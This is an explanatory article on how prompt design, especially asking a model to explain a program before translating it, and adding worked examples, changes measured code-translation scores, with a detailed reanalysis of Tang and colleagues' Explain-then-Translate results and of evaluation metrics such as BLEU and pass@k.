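# How prompt framing changes measured code-translation ability in language models, and how evaluations should control for it

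## What a code-translation benchmark measures and where the prompt enters

Code translation means rewriting a program in another programming language so that it still does the same thing. Companies need it when they move old software to a language their programmers still know. Doing this by hand is slow and expensive. For example, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia spent around $750 million and five years moving its platform from COBOL to Java (Lachaux, Roziere et al., 2020, *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages*). Most older tools use rules that experts wrote for one pair of languages. Researchers now mostly use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn from huge amounts of text and code and respond to a written request called a prompt.

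A code-translation benchmark is a set of programs and a procedure for scoring their translations. The score depends on the model, the prompt, how the evaluator extracts the code from the model's output, and what the evaluator tests. People tend to quote it as a fact about the model alone, as in "this model translates 65% of programs correctly".

### One program in two languages

The function below, an example from Lachaux and colleagues, returns the average of two whole numbers. The first version is in C++ and the second in Python.

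```
int compute_average(int a, int b) {
    return (a + b) / 2;
}
```

```
def compute_average(a, b):
    return (a + b) // 2
```

Apart from syntax, the two differ in one important character, the second slash in Python's whole-number division operator. In C++, a single slash between two whole numbers drops the remainder, so the average of 2 and 3 is 2. In Python, a single slash gives 2.5, and a double slash gives 2. Lachaux and colleagues' translation model, TransCoder, wrote the single slash in its first attempt. *Leveraging Automated Unit Tests for Unsupervised Code Translation* (2021) reports that it often made this mistake. One function in that paper adds up (n / i) * i for every i from 1 to n. For n = 4, the correct total is 15, but Python's single slash gives 16.

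Even the double slash is not quite right, because C++ integer division rounds towards zero and Python's `//` rounds down. For inputs −1 and −2, the C++ function returns −1 and the Python function returns −2. Lachaux and colleagues present this translation as correct, and it will pass any test whose inputs are not negative. A passing score shows only that the two functions agree on the tested inputs.

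### Why evaluators run the code

Instead of running a translation, an evaluation can compare its text with a reference version. BLEU, a measure from the translation of human languages, counts the short sequences of words or symbols that the two texts share. CodeBLEU is a weighted sum of four parts: BLEU, a version of BLEU that gives more weight to programming keywords, a comparison of syntax trees, and a comparison of how data flows between variables.

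Both measures penalise a correct program that looks different from the reference. Only 3.1% of TransCoder's translations from C++ to Java matched the reference text, while 60.9% returned the right outputs. Giving credit to bad translations is a worse error, and both measures do this too. Ahmad, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022), in *Summarize and Generate to Back-translate*, trained one model that learned only to copy its Java input when it should have written Python. It scored 31.2 on BLEU and 36.6 on CodeBLEU, both out of 100, but none of its outputs passed the tests. Ahmad, Tushar and colleagues (2021), in *AVATAR*, report that PLBART, a model trained on source code, reached a BLEU score of 69.7 from Python to Java. Although 78.3% of its programs ran without an error, only 0.8% gave the right answers.

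Across the six language directions that Lachaux and colleagues tested, BLEU and the share of working translations produce the same ranking. Their figures show that BLEU is a poor guide to the size of the gaps between directions, which is a narrower claim than their conclusion that BLEU does not correlate well with correctness. Between C++-to-Python and Python-to-Java, BLEU falls by 5.5 points, from 70.1 to 64.6, while the share of working translations falls by 19.8 percentage points, from 44.5% to 24.7%. BLEU is even less useful for comparing programs written for the same problem. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, plotted the BLEU scores of right and wrong programs for four problems and found that the two groups overlapped heavily. *CodeForge-MA* (2026) still uses CodeBLEU to follow the progress of training, but never to choose between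 models.

### From source program to score

*CodeTransBenchmark* (Kowalczuk, Weißl and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical pipeline. A source program goes into a prompt template, the model generates an output, a script extracts the code, a compiler builds it, tests run, and the results are combined into a score. The evaluator makes a choice at each stage.

The first is which source programs to keep. Before translating anything, Kowalczuk and colleagues ran the programs they had taken from AVATAR and dropped those that failed, 27 of the 249 in Java and 27 of the 250 in Python. Macedo, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of the Output Format on the Evaluation*, instead dropped programs longer than 3,072 tokens (the word fragments that models process).

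The prompt template is a text with blanks for the source program and the names of the two languages. Whoever writes it chooses the wording, the format instructions, the number of worked examples and what other information the model sees. *Explain-then-Translate* (Tang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) supplies the first line of the target function, with its name and arguments. *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) includes the unit tests in the problem description. A model that can read the tests has an easier task than one that cannot, even if both scores are labelled "C++ to Python".

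The model then writes its output one token at a time, drawing each from a list of likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely token, and at temperature zero it always picks the most likely one. Xinyun Chen and colleagues used zero for a single translation, Tang and colleagues used 0.2 and drew 20 programs per problem, and Kowalczuk and colleagues used 0.7. The evaluator must also decide when to stop the model. In *MultiPL-E*, Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues (2022) gave one model the opening line of a function for the mean, and it went on to write functions for the variance and the standard deviation. They cut off such output with stop sequences, which are strings that mark the start of something new.

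Code extraction separates the program from any surrounding remarks, and if it fails, a correct translation counts as wrong. Compilation involves smaller decisions. For instance, in Java, a file's name should match the main class inside it, so Kowalczuk and colleagues rename the class automatically and mark the translation as failed if they find no suitable class.

The choice of tests determines which translations count as correct. Lachaux and colleagues ran each function on 10 random inputs. One function checks whether a number, written as a string of digits, is divisible by 13. Given random letters, it would return "false" every time, so a translation that always returned "false" would pass. To avoid this, they alternated between letters, digits, and strings of zeros and ones, and checked by hand every function that gave the same output on all 10 inputs.

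### Computational accuracy and pass@k

Lachaux and colleagues introduced computational accuracy, the share of translated programs that run and give the expected output on every test. They also report a looser version under the same name, which counts a function as solved if any of up to 25 translations generated by the model passes. From Java to Python, this raises the figure from 35.0% to 68.7%, so a reader needs to know which version a paper uses.

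Pass@k makes the number of attempts explicit. It is the estimated probability that at least one of k generated programs passes all its tests. Evaluators generate n programs for a problem, where n is at least k, count the c programs that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k programs, picked at random from the n without putting any back, all come from the n − c failures. Subtracting it from one leaves the chance of at least one success. The benchmark's score is the average over all problems.

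Suppose a model writes 20 translations of one program and 13 pass. Then n = 20, c = 13, and for k = 1:

pass@1 = 1 − C(7, 1) / C(20, 1) = 1 − 7/20 = 0.65

For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, the share of successes. For k = 2 it gives 1 − 21/190, or about 0.889. Computing 1 − 0.35² from the 0.65 success rate instead gives about 0.878, but Mark Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased.

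If an evaluator draws only one program per problem, pass@1 and computational accuracy are the same number. Drawing more programs makes the pass@1 estimate less noisy. *PythonSaga* (2024) notes that most papers report pass@1 but that the number of samples per problem varies widely. For example, StarCoder's developers used 200 samples for open models and 20 for those they reached through a paid interface. For a single problem with a true success rate of 65%, the standard error is about 11 percentage points with 20 samples and about 3 with 200. Averaging over many problems removes much of this noise.

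The best temperature also depends on k. Mark Chen and colleagues found that one of their models did best at 0.2 for pass@1 and at 0.8 for pass@100, since more varied samples help when only one of the hundred has to be correct.

### The datasets

Five collections recur in this research. Lachaux and colleagues took theirs from GeeksforGeeks, a website that publishes solutions to the same exercise in several languages. *CodeNet* (Puri, Kung and colleagues, 2021) gathers submissions from two online judges, sites that set programming problems and mark the answers automatically. AVATAR draws on contest and practice sites. Mark Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval problems by hand because their models had trained on much of the public code on GitHub. MultiPL-E adapts HumanEval and MBPP, a similar Python set, to other languages by translating each function's first line, descriptive comment and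 tests.

| Dataset | Size | Languages | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeeksforGeeks functions (TransCoder) | 852 parallel functions; 463 to 481 per language in the test set have tests | C++, Java, Python | 10 random inputs per function |
| CodeNet | 4,053 problems, 13.9 million submissions | 55 | Sample inputs and outputs; test data for 51% of problems |
| AVATAR | 9,515 problems, of which 250 have tests | Java, Python | Several per program |
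| HumanEval | 164 problems | Python | 7.7 per problem on average |
| MultiPL-E | HumanEval and MBPP problems | 18 besides Python | The original tests, translated |

Studies that name the same dataset can use different programs from it. Translation studies use small parts of CodeNet. Macedo and colleagues started from 1,000 programs, 200 each in C, C++, Go, Java and Python. They paired each program with the four other languages and, after filtering, kept 3,820 translation tasks, 191 for each of 20 directions. For C++ to Python on the TransCoder set, Lachaux and colleagues report 463 functions with tests, while Xinyun Chen and colleagues report 560 problems.

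In the original HumanEval and MultiPL-E, the model reads an English description and writes the function. Tang and colleagues turned them into translation benchmarks by replacing the description with a correct Python program. They had first looked at the TransCoder functions and another collection, and estimated that more than a quarter of the examples had a faulty reference program or inadequate tests. On such examples, part of any difference in scores between two prompts may come from the tests.

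### The prompt types

Nearly all the experiments use one or more of four kinds of prompt, which differ in what the model's context contains when it starts to write the target program.

| Prompt type | Short wording | In view during translation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | "Translate this Python program to R." | The source program |
| Explain-first | "Explain in a few sentences what this Python program does, then rewrite it in R." | The source program and the explanation |
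| Description-only | First "Describe what this program does", then, in a separate request, "Write an R program that does the following" | The description alone |
| With examples | Any of the above, after one solved case (one-shot) or several (few-shot) | The examples as well |

A prompt with no solved example is zero-shot. Tang and colleagues illustrate the direct and explain-first prompts with a function that finds the largest divisor of a number n, other than n itself. The Python original counts down from n − 1. Under the direct prompt, the model wrote an R loop that starts at n, so for 15 it returns 15 instead of 5. Under the explain-first prompt, the model first wrote that the function goes through the integers "from 'n-1' down to '1'", and its R loop then started at n − 1. The example shows how an explanation could help, though Tang and colleagues picked it to make that point.

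The types combine, which makes some comparisons hard to interpret. Kowalczuk and colleagues' preferred prompt contains one worked example and an instruction to put the code inside a marked block. If it beats a plain request, the example may have improved the translation, or the instruction may have made the code easier to extract.

### Where explain-first prompting came from

Translating code through English predates prompting. In their 2022 paper, Ahmad and colleagues trained PLBART to summarize programs in English and to write programs from such summaries. Doing one after the other translates between Java and Python using only the English summary, which is description-only translation. This method reached a computational accuracy of only 0.2% in each direction. The summary in their worked example is a single vague sentence, with far too little detail to reconstruct the function. But the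 method did produce rough pairs of Java and Python programs for the first steps of further training, after which the model reached 40.4% from Java to Python.

In chain-of-thought prompting, introduced in 2022, a model writes out intermediate steps in words before it answers, while the original question remains in its context. Xinyun Chen and colleagues compare their use of code explanations to this method. Their paper is mainly about self-debugging, in which a model runs its program, explains the code line by line and then repairs it. In a side experiment without debugging, they asked Codex, an OpenAI model, to explain the C++ source before translating it to Python. Accuracy rose by 2 to 3 percentage points whether they drew few samples or many.

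That gain is small, and it comes from one model and one pair of languages, with a prompt that already included three worked examples. Tang and colleagues cite this finding and tested explanations in 36 translation directions, where they helped most when the prompt included no examples.

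## The main controlled experiment: explaining a program before translating it

Tang and colleagues tested whether the gain that Xinyun Chen and colleagues had found in C++-to-Python translation would extend to other language pairs, especially those involving languages that are less common in training data. Between March and June 2023, they compared direct and explain-first prompts on the same programs, with and without worked examples. Most of their results are for GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT at the time.

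### How the experiment worked

The dataset, MultiPL-C2C, covers 19 languages. In the main experiment, models translate 154 to 161 Python programs into each of the other 18 languages. A second experiment covers 16 language pairs, such as Java to Julia and Racket to Java. The paper gives a total of 36 translation directions, but its two main tables have 34 entries combined, and Python to JavaScript and Python to D appear in both.

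The experiment separated common languages from rare ones using classes that Cassano and colleagues had built from GitHub activity and the TIOBE index, a popularity ranking. JavaScript, Python, Java, C++ and TypeScript are "high-resource", Bash, Lua, Racket, Julia and D are "extremely low-resource", and the rest fall in between. JavaScript made up 14.3% of GitHub activity and Julia 0.1%. The classes are a proxy for the amount of each language in a model's training data, which outsiders cannot check for GPT-3.5.

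The explain-first prompt has two steps. The model first explains the source program, and a stop sequence ends its output before it starts translating. It then receives the program, the explanation and the first line of the target function, and writes the rest of the function. The score is pass@1, calculated from 20 programs sampled per problem at temperature 0.2.

Tang and colleagues tried explanations at three levels of detail. The short explanation is a few sentences about the whole program. The line-by-line explanation goes through the code in order. The detailed explanation also breaks complicated lines into fragments and explains each fragment before the whole line. When the prompt contained no examples, the short explanations were on average about 1.6 times as long as the source program, and the other two were about five times as long.

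For the 18 directions from Python, the researchers generated each explanation once, with Java as the stated target. They then used a script to remove any mention of Java and reused the text for all 18 languages. A difference between Lua and Rust, for example, therefore comes from writing the code, not from one language happening to get better explanations. The 18 results are also not independent, since one bad explanation can make the translation of that program fail in every language. When the researchers instead generated new short explanations for each target language, the scores did not change significantly (p = 0.09).

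The experiment did not control for the role assigned to the model, so the two conditions differ in more than the explanation. The full direct prompt describes the model as a "helpful and faithful compiler", while the explain-first prompts describe an AI assistant that understands all programming languages.

### Scores without worked examples

The table gives GPT-3.5's pass@1, in percent, for eight of the target languages and the mean over all 18.

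| Python to | Direct | Short explanation | Detailed explanation | Direct, 4 examples | Short, 4 examples | Detailed, 4 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 85.5 | 84.8 | 83.2 | 86.6 | 87.3 | 87.8 |
| C++ | 76.6 | 82.1 | 79.1 | 84.3 | 77.8 | 83.9 |
| Java | 76.0 | 82.9 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 82.1 | 86.5 |
| Ruby | 78.3 | 78.3 | 82.7 | 82.9 | 80.4 | 80.7 |
| Scala | 63.7 | 74.7 | 73.8 | 76.7 | 73.7 | 75.5 |
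| Bash | 51.3 | 55.4 | 56.4 | 74.8 | 73.1 | 72.5 |
| Racket | 31.3 | 41.3 | 36.1 | 43.2 | 44.7 | 45.3 |
| Julia | 61.6 | 70.5 | 68.9 | 65.3 | 69.4 | 71.1 |
| Mean of 18 | 62.5 | 68.1 | 67.6 | 71.8 | 70.9 | 72.1 |

With no examples in the prompt, the short explanation raised the score in 16 of the 18 languages. Racket gained 10 points with it, and Java gained 8 points with the detailed version. With the short explanation, Ruby's score did not change and JavaScript's fell by 0.7 points. Each of the 161 programs is worth about 0.6 points, so the JavaScript result is close to no change.

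Tang and colleagues summarize these results as an average improvement of 12%. This is a relative gain, which readers can easily mistake for 12 percentage points. The mean score rises from 62.5% to 68.1% with the short explanation, a gain of 5.6 points.

The averaging method also makes the figure larger. The paper's more exact number, 11.5%, matches the result of taking the best of the three explanations for each language, dividing its gain by the direct score, and averaging the 18 percentages. Picking the best of three after seeing the scores favours explanations, because some of the variation between the three is noise. The short explanation alone gives 10.1% by the same method. Languages with low direct scores also have a large effect on this average. Racket's 10-point gain is a relative gain of 32%, and without Racket the 10.1% would be 8.8%.

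Some of the improvement is in reliability. Mean pass@10 is 71.7% with the direct prompt and 75.3% with the short explanation. The gap shrinks from 5.6 points to 3.7, so for some programs the direct prompt could already produce a correct translation, but less often.

### What happens when the prompt includes examples

Adding four worked examples to the direct prompt helped more than any explanation did, raising the mean from 62.5% to 71.8%. The direct prompt with examples beat the short explanation without examples in 17 of 18 languages, all but Julia. The difference was largest in Bash, where the examples added 23.5 points and the short explanation added 4.1.

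With the examples in the prompt, explanations added almost nothing. Tang and colleagues report an average relative gain of 1.1%, again using the best of the three explanations for each language. Even by this generous measure, 8 of the 18 languages did worse than with the direct prompt. On average, the line-by-line explanation matched the direct prompt, the detailed explanation scored 0.4 points higher, and the short explanation scored 0.9 points lower. The short explanation lowered C++ from 84.3% to 77.8%, about ten programs, and Swift from 72.7% to 67.1%. Julia still gained up to 6.8 points.

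One of the published scores for the short explanation is probably wrong. For PHP with four examples, the main table gives 81.7%, but an appendix gives 76.4% for the same condition. The paper also lists a pass@10 of 78.7%. Pass@10 cannot be lower than pass@1 on the same programs, so 76.4% is more plausible. With that correction, the short explanation's mean falls to 70.6%, and the explanation lowers the score in 11 languages instead of 10.

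One likely reason examples cancel the benefit of explaining first is that examples and explanations fix some of the same mistakes. Without examples, explanations led to fewer syntax errors and fewer outputs that contained only placeholder comments such as "TODO", but they did not reduce the overall number of programs that ran but gave wrong answers. A worked example also shows the model what a complete, valid answer looks like. With four examples in the prompt, explaining first hardly changed the mix of errors.

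Tang and colleagues also report that languages that gained more from explanations tended to gain more from examples. The r² is 0.151, so one gain accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the other, though they call the correlation good. This is weak evidence that explanations and examples help in the same way.

The second reason they suggest is that the model copies the style of example explanations, which reduces the variety of what it writes. To test this, they kept the four examples but inserted short explanations that the model had written without seeing any. The mean rose from 70.6% to 71.6%, using the corrected PHP score. This is a real difference between the two kinds of explanation, but it only raises explain-first prompting to the direct prompt's score.

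The choice of examples also matters. Tang and colleagues picked all four from HumanEval and developed them using Python-to-Java translation. The first shows how to handle a function defined inside another function, which GPT-3.5 translated badly. The last contains a single long, complicated line, because GPT-3.5 often explained such lines incorrectly. Four randomly chosen programs might help less.

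Still, one example can match an explanation. In a smaller test on Java, PHP, Perl and Racket, the direct prompt averaged 58.5%, compared with 68.1% when one correct example was added and 67.4% with the short explanation. When GPT-3.5 had written the example's translation and nobody had checked it, the average was 64.8%. An explanation is therefore more attractive when no verified translation is available as an example.

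Newer studies also find that examples matter, although they do not test whether adding explanations helps further. In *When Many-Shot Prompting Fails*, Rafiei Oskooei, Cosdan and colleagues (2025) gave three of Google's Gemini models between 0 and 625 randomly chosen examples. They call their measure pass@1, but it counts translations that compile, whether or not they pass the tests. On this measure, Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 53.8% with no examples to 61.8% with 25, and all three models did worse with 625 examples than at their peak.

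In *Large Language Models for Quantum Code Translation* (2026), adding one example to the prompt raised pass@1 by about 8 to 18 points across two models and two target toolkits, though the test had only 43 tasks. The effect can be much smaller. A one-example prompt worked best for three of the four small open models that Kowalczuk and colleagues tested, but it beat the next best prompt by only about one point.

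### Differences between languages

Tang and colleagues conclude that explanations help more when the target language is rare. With the best explanation for each language, the average relative gain was 6.2% for high-resource targets and 14.5% for extremely low-resource ones. The gap is smaller in absolute terms, with the short explanation adding 4.5 points for high-resource targets and 5.8 for extremely low-resource ones. The largest gain, 7.5 points, was in the low-resource group between them (Perl, R, Rust, Scala and Swift). The order reverses if the groups are compared by the share of failed translations the explanation fixed, which was about 22% for high-resource targets and 11% for extremely low-resource ones. Whether the target had static types, as Java does, made no significant difference.

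The second experiment also varies the source language. The table shows mean pass@1 without examples for four groups of four language pairs. "Common" means high-resource and "rare" means extremely low-resource.

| Source to target | Direct | Short | Line-by-line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common to common | 83.0 | 83.3 | 85.1 | 84.5 |
| Common to rare | 50.4 | 58.0 | 56.8 | 57.0 |
| Rare to common | 81.7 | 82.0 | 80.9 | 80.3 |
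| Rare to rare | 50.7 | 55.6 | 54.0 | 52.8 |

Explaining the program first helped little when translating from a rare language into a common one, and more detailed explanations lowered the mean score. Tang and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 explains programs in rare languages poorly, so longer explanations contain more mistakes. They may be right, but the effect varied widely between language pairs. With the short explanation, Racket to Java rose from 65.9% to 77.1%, while D to C++ fell from 88.4% to 81.4%.

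The direct prompt's score predicts the effect of an explanation better than the rarity of the source language does. In all 11 pairs where the direct prompt scored below 80%, the short explanation raised the score by 0.3 to 15.6 points. In the five pairs above 80%, the change ranged from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 0.4. This fits the paper's finding that explanations mostly help with individual programs that the direct prompt tends to get wrong. The pairs also use different sets of programs. For example, the two with D as the source cover only 116 problems, so their scores are not directly comparable with those from Python.

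One of the five high-scoring pairs is C++ to Python, where Xinyun Chen and colleagues had found a gain for Codex. GPT-3.5 did slightly worse on this pair when it explained the program first. Its score fell from 92.3% to 90.2% without examples and from 93.9% to 89.9% with four.

Tang and colleagues also tested C++-to-Python translation on the TransCoder functions from the earlier study. When they supplied the first line of the Python function, explaining first made almost no difference (81.0% against 81.7%). When they left that line out, explaining first lowered the score from 80.8% to 69.1%. Many of the C++ functions take an argument that looks redundant, such as the number of array elements to process. After describing the purpose of such a function, the model often wrote a more natural Python version that took only the array. The program then failed because the tests still called it with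 two arguments.

The main experiment always supplies the first line of the target function, which prevents this error. Its gains may not carry over to prompts that don't specify the function's arguments.

### How much detail to ask for

The results do not clearly favour one level of detail. Without examples, the three explanations average between 67.6% and 68.3% over the 18 languages, and each is best for about a third of them. The model writes less than a third as much text for the short one.

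According to Tang and colleagues, common target languages benefit from detailed explanations and rare ones from shorter, more abstract explanations. The first half of this claim is hard to see in the results when the prompt contains no examples. Java and TypeScript did best with the detailed explanation, but JavaScript and C++ did best with the short one, which also has the higher mean across the four languages. With four examples in the prompt, the detailed explanation leads for these languages, at 86.6% against 83.9%. In the 16 further pairs, however, the detailed explanation averages 71.8% when the prompt includes examples, below both the short explanation (73.8%) and the direct prompt (74.0%).

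### Results for four models

Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment without examples on three open models: the code models CodeGen2-1B and CodeGen2-16B, and a third they call Llama2CodeInstruct-34B. These have about 1 billion, 16 billion, and 34 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The table compares average results for the direct prompt and the short explanation across the 18 directions from Python.

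| Model | Direct | Short explanation | Change in points | Relative change | Languages that did worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen2-1B | 4.5 | 7.3 | +2.8 | +61% | 1 |
| CodeGen2-16B | 26.9 | 26.3 | −0.6 | −2% | 10 |
| Llama2CodeInstruct-34B | 43.4 | 47.5 | +4.1 | +9% | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.5 | 68.1 | +5.6 | +9% | 1 |

The smallest model has by far the largest relative gain but still fails more than 90% of the time. In percentage points, the gain grows with model size, except for CodeGen2-16B. With the short explanation, that model did worse in all eight high- and medium-resource target languages, including a fall from 47.7% to 40.4% in Java, but improved in most of the rarer ones. The line-by-line explanation gave it an average gain of 0.9 points. Results for the other language pairs were just as uneven. With the short explanation, C++ to Python rose from 38.0% to 57.2%, while D to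 C++ fell from 53.1% to 47.6%.

Tang and colleagues guess that CodeGen2-16B writes worse explanations because it connects English and code less well. They did not test this on the 16B model, but a test on CodeGen2-1B shows that the quality of the explanation can matter. When they gave the smaller model GPT-3.5's explanations instead of its own, it did better in 12 of 18 languages. In JavaScript, it scored 4.6% with the direct prompt, 15.4% with its own short explanation and 19.3% with GPT-3.5's.

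The evaluator's choice of prompt affects comparisons between models. Llama2CodeInstruct-34B leads CodeGen2-16B by 16.5 points with the direct prompt and by 21.3 points with the short explanation, although the order of the four models stays the same.

### Limits that the authors acknowledge

The programs are short, self-contained functions, and Tang and colleagues say it is unclear whether such functions represent the code people need to translate. They are also unsure whether the results would hold for more powerful models, such as GPT-4. Their most important reservation is that explanations add little once the prompt contains a few worked examples. Such examples are usually feasible to collect for a pair of languages, so Tang and colleagues write that explanations "may not actually be useful for many applications".

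## Which part of an explanation changes the translation

When the prompt had no examples, GPT-3.5 translated programs better if it explained them first. There are three plausible reasons. The explanation may work out what the program does, which the translation can then use. It also adds text before the answer, and because a model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, the extra text gives it more computation to work with. Finally, the explanation may affect the form of the output, since a description of a finished function is more likely to be followed by a finished function than by a comment like "TODO".

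These accounts predict different results when the model is given a wrong explanation, such as one of a different program. If the gain came only from understanding, that explanation would be useless. If it came only from extra text, any text of the same length would work equally well. If it came only from a cue, the text would have to read like an explanation of a program, but it could describe any program.

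### Damaging the explanation

Tang and colleagues tested this with ablations, experiments that damage or remove one part of a method to see how much the results depend on it. They used four target languages in which explanations had helped a lot. The table shows the percentage-point change from the direct prompt for short explanations without examples.

| Explanation in the prompt | Java | PHP | Swift | Racket | Mean |
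|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 6.9 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Sentences shuffled | 5.1 | 7.9 | 4.5 | 7.6 | 6.3 |
| Names obscured | 3.8 | 9.3 | 7.9 | 7.3 | 7.1 |
| Half the sentences deleted | 5.6 | 7.2 | 4.0 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| A quarter of the words deleted | 1.8 | 7.7 | 3.4 | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Half the words deleted | 0.1 | 3.3 | −1.1 | 5.8 | 2.0 |
| From a random program | 3.8 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
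| From a similar program | −0.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 | −0.2 | 1.7 |
| Empty | −1.5 | −54.1 | −10.0 | 3.0 | −15.7 |

Shuffling the sentences lowered the score by only 1.6 points on average. The source program was still in the prompt, and it shows the order of the steps. Order can matter more in other settings. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) reports that models trained on worked solutions lost far more accuracy when steps were shuffled, deleted or inserted than when the content of the steps was wrong.

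The researchers replaced the names of functions and variables with labels such as FUNC_0 and VAR_1. For a function called `make_palindrome`, the explanation then described only what happens to the string, without mentioning palindromes. Such explanations worked nearly as well as the originals, so the model did not need the explanation to refer to particular names in the code.

Deleting half the sentences in an explanation leaves a gain of 6.0 points, while deleting half the words leaves only 2.0. Both remove roughly the same amount of text, so the amount of extra text cannot explain the difference. Tang and colleagues conclude that the explanation has to be fluent, which is plausible, although deleting random words can also change the meaning of a sentence.

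These results also suggest that the model relies less on meaning when the target language is rare. When half the words in the explanation are removed, Racket keeps 5.8 points of its 10-point gain, while Java keeps almost none of its gain. But an explanation of a random program preserves about half the gain in both languages, so the difference between them depends on how the explanation is damaged. The comparison also includes only one language from each resource class.

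### Wrong explanations

An explanation of a random program gave between 51% and 71% of the gain from an explanation of the program being translated. With line-by-line explanations, the range was 52% to 85%. Irrelevant explanations therefore produced at least half of the gain in all eight comparisons, so understanding the program cannot account for all of it. Tang and colleagues write in a heading that explanations need to be "coherent, relevant, and correct", which is too strong for these results. They add that models still improve when the content is completely wrong.

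The average difference between the right explanation and a random one is 3.4 points, or about five programs out of 160, so these shares are rough. Choosing languages with large gains probably also inflates the figures for the intact explanation. An irrelevant explanation may sometimes mislead the model, so the benefit of form alone could be larger than 4.5 points.

Translation was worse with explanations of similar programs than with random explanations. The researchers retrieved the similar programs with BM25, a standard method for matching documents by their words. For a function that checks whether round brackets balance, BM25 retrieved one that does the same for angle brackets. For a function that computes Fibonacci numbers by adding the previous two terms, it retrieved one that adds the previous three. The explanations of these programs were nearly right, but in Java and Racket they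 removed the whole gain from explanation.

This is the best evidence that the model uses the content. If only the amount or style of text mattered, a similar program's explanation should do as well as a random one. *From Harm to Help* (2025) suggests that the similar explanation does worse because it gives the model more to copy. In mathematics problems, models often copied steps from a worked example that shared much of its wording with the new question, even where those steps did not apply.

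The remaining gain is consistent with the explanation acting as a cue. Intact explanations reduced syntax errors and placeholder comments but not wrong answers, and better understanding should have reduced all three. Counting the same errors in translations made with random explanations would test this more directly.

Accurate human-written descriptions helped GPT-3.5 no more than its own explanations did. In a Python-to-Java test, it scored 81.3% when the prompt included HumanEval's human-written description of the program and 85.4% when it included the model's own summary. The model attempted each program only once, and the difference amounts to six or seven programs.

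If explanations help by improving the model's understanding of the code, they should help more when the code is harder to read. Obscuring the names in the source program gave mixed results. The gain from short explanations grew from 6.1 to 21.3 points in Swift and from 8.6 to 12.4 in PHP, but it shrank in Java and Racket.

### The empty explanation

The strangest result is for PHP, where the score was 68.4% with the direct prompt but 14.3% when the explanation was left blank. The paper's appendices do not explain the drop, but they contain two clues.

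GPT-3.5 seems to have been prone to writing placeholders in PHP. In another experiment, the model translated Python to Java through an intermediate program in a third language. When the intermediate program was incorrect PHP, 42% of the Java outputs contained only placeholders, compared with none when it was incorrect Racket. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that the PHP programs were themselves placeholders.

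The other clue is the set of stop sequences for PHP, which end the output at any new line that starts with a comment marker. If the model began with such a comment, the evaluation would have cut off all the code after it. Either cause is possible, and the published results don't show which one produced the 54-point fall, so it should not count as a measure of the effect of an explanation on translation.

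The blank explanation still helps control for the different role that the explain-first prompt assigns to the model. With the explanation blank, scores were lower than with the direct prompt in Java, PHP and Swift, so the new role and instructions do not seem to be enough to produce the gain. In Racket, however, the score was 3 points higher. An empty heading is also unusual input for a model and may itself lower scores.

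### Wrong examples

Worked examples show a similar pattern. In their one-example test, Tang and colleagues also varied whether the example's translation was correct. The table shows the average over Java, PHP, Perl and Racket.

| Prompt | Mean pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Direct, no example | 58.5 |
| Same example every time, correct | 68.1 |
| Same example every time, incorrect | 65.4 |
| Similar program as example, correct | 69.4 |
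| Similar program as example, incorrect | 54.7 |

An incorrect translation in a fixed example preserved about 70% of the benefit, so the example must have helped mainly by showing what an answer looks like. When the example was a program similar to the one being translated, an incorrect translation lowered the score below that of the direct prompt. Part of this drop comes from the choice of programs, because the researchers could run this test only where they had an incorrect translation to show, and those programs were probably harder.

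### Newer studies of reasoning content

Research from 2025 and 2026 also finds that content matters, but not in every task. *Can Emulating Semantic Translation Help LLMs with Code Translation?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used pseudocode, an informal outline of a program's steps, instead of an explanation. Five models translated solutions to 323 programming problems between six languages, with the source program still provided. When the researchers replaced each model's own pseudocode with pseudocode by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, average pass@10 rose from 92.7% to 95.9% on easy problems and from 63.7% to 70.2% on hard ones.

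Both sets of pseudocode followed the same instructions, so a general cue about form is unlikely to explain this improvement. A stronger model wrote the explanations, so the improvement does not show that a model benefits from explaining a program to itself. The weakest of the five models, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, gained 9.5 points on hard problems, and the 32-billion-parameter model from the same family gained 3.1.

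Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation*, found that poor reasoning can be worse than none. Six models wrote functions in 12 languages from English descriptions, with a pass rate of 71.9% without reasoning. Adding reasoning written by GPT-5-Mini raised the rate to 76.7%, while reasoning written by a 7-billion-parameter model using the same template lowered it to 69.2%. The better reasoning was also two and a half times as long, so the comparison does not isolate quality. GPT-5, the strongest of the six, did worse with either kind of reasoning than with none.

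*Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (Leelar, Chorasiya and colleagues, 2026), a study of database queries, suggests otherwise. It tested four models, two of them in two settings each, on 304 questions to answer with code in SQL or pandas, a Python library for data tables. The study compared coherent reasoning with unrelated filler, scrambled reasoning, and reasoning for a different question. These three alternatives each averaged within half a point of coherent reasoning.

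However, coherent reasoning beat a direct request by only about 1.3 points in this test, so the controls had little gain to remove. Also, the models wrote the coherent reasoning themselves, while the prompt supplied the other texts. Leelar and colleagues say that their controls cannot separate the effects of meaning, order, length and structure.

Extra text can help with other kinds of tasks even when it is meaningless. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that filler improved accuracy on four families of puzzles when it came between the question and the answer, but not when it came before the question. The model Kimi K2.5 solved 28.7% of systems of equations without filler and 45.8% after writing 25 counting tokens. An explanation also comes between the source program and its translation, so extra computation may account for some of the gain from a random explanation.

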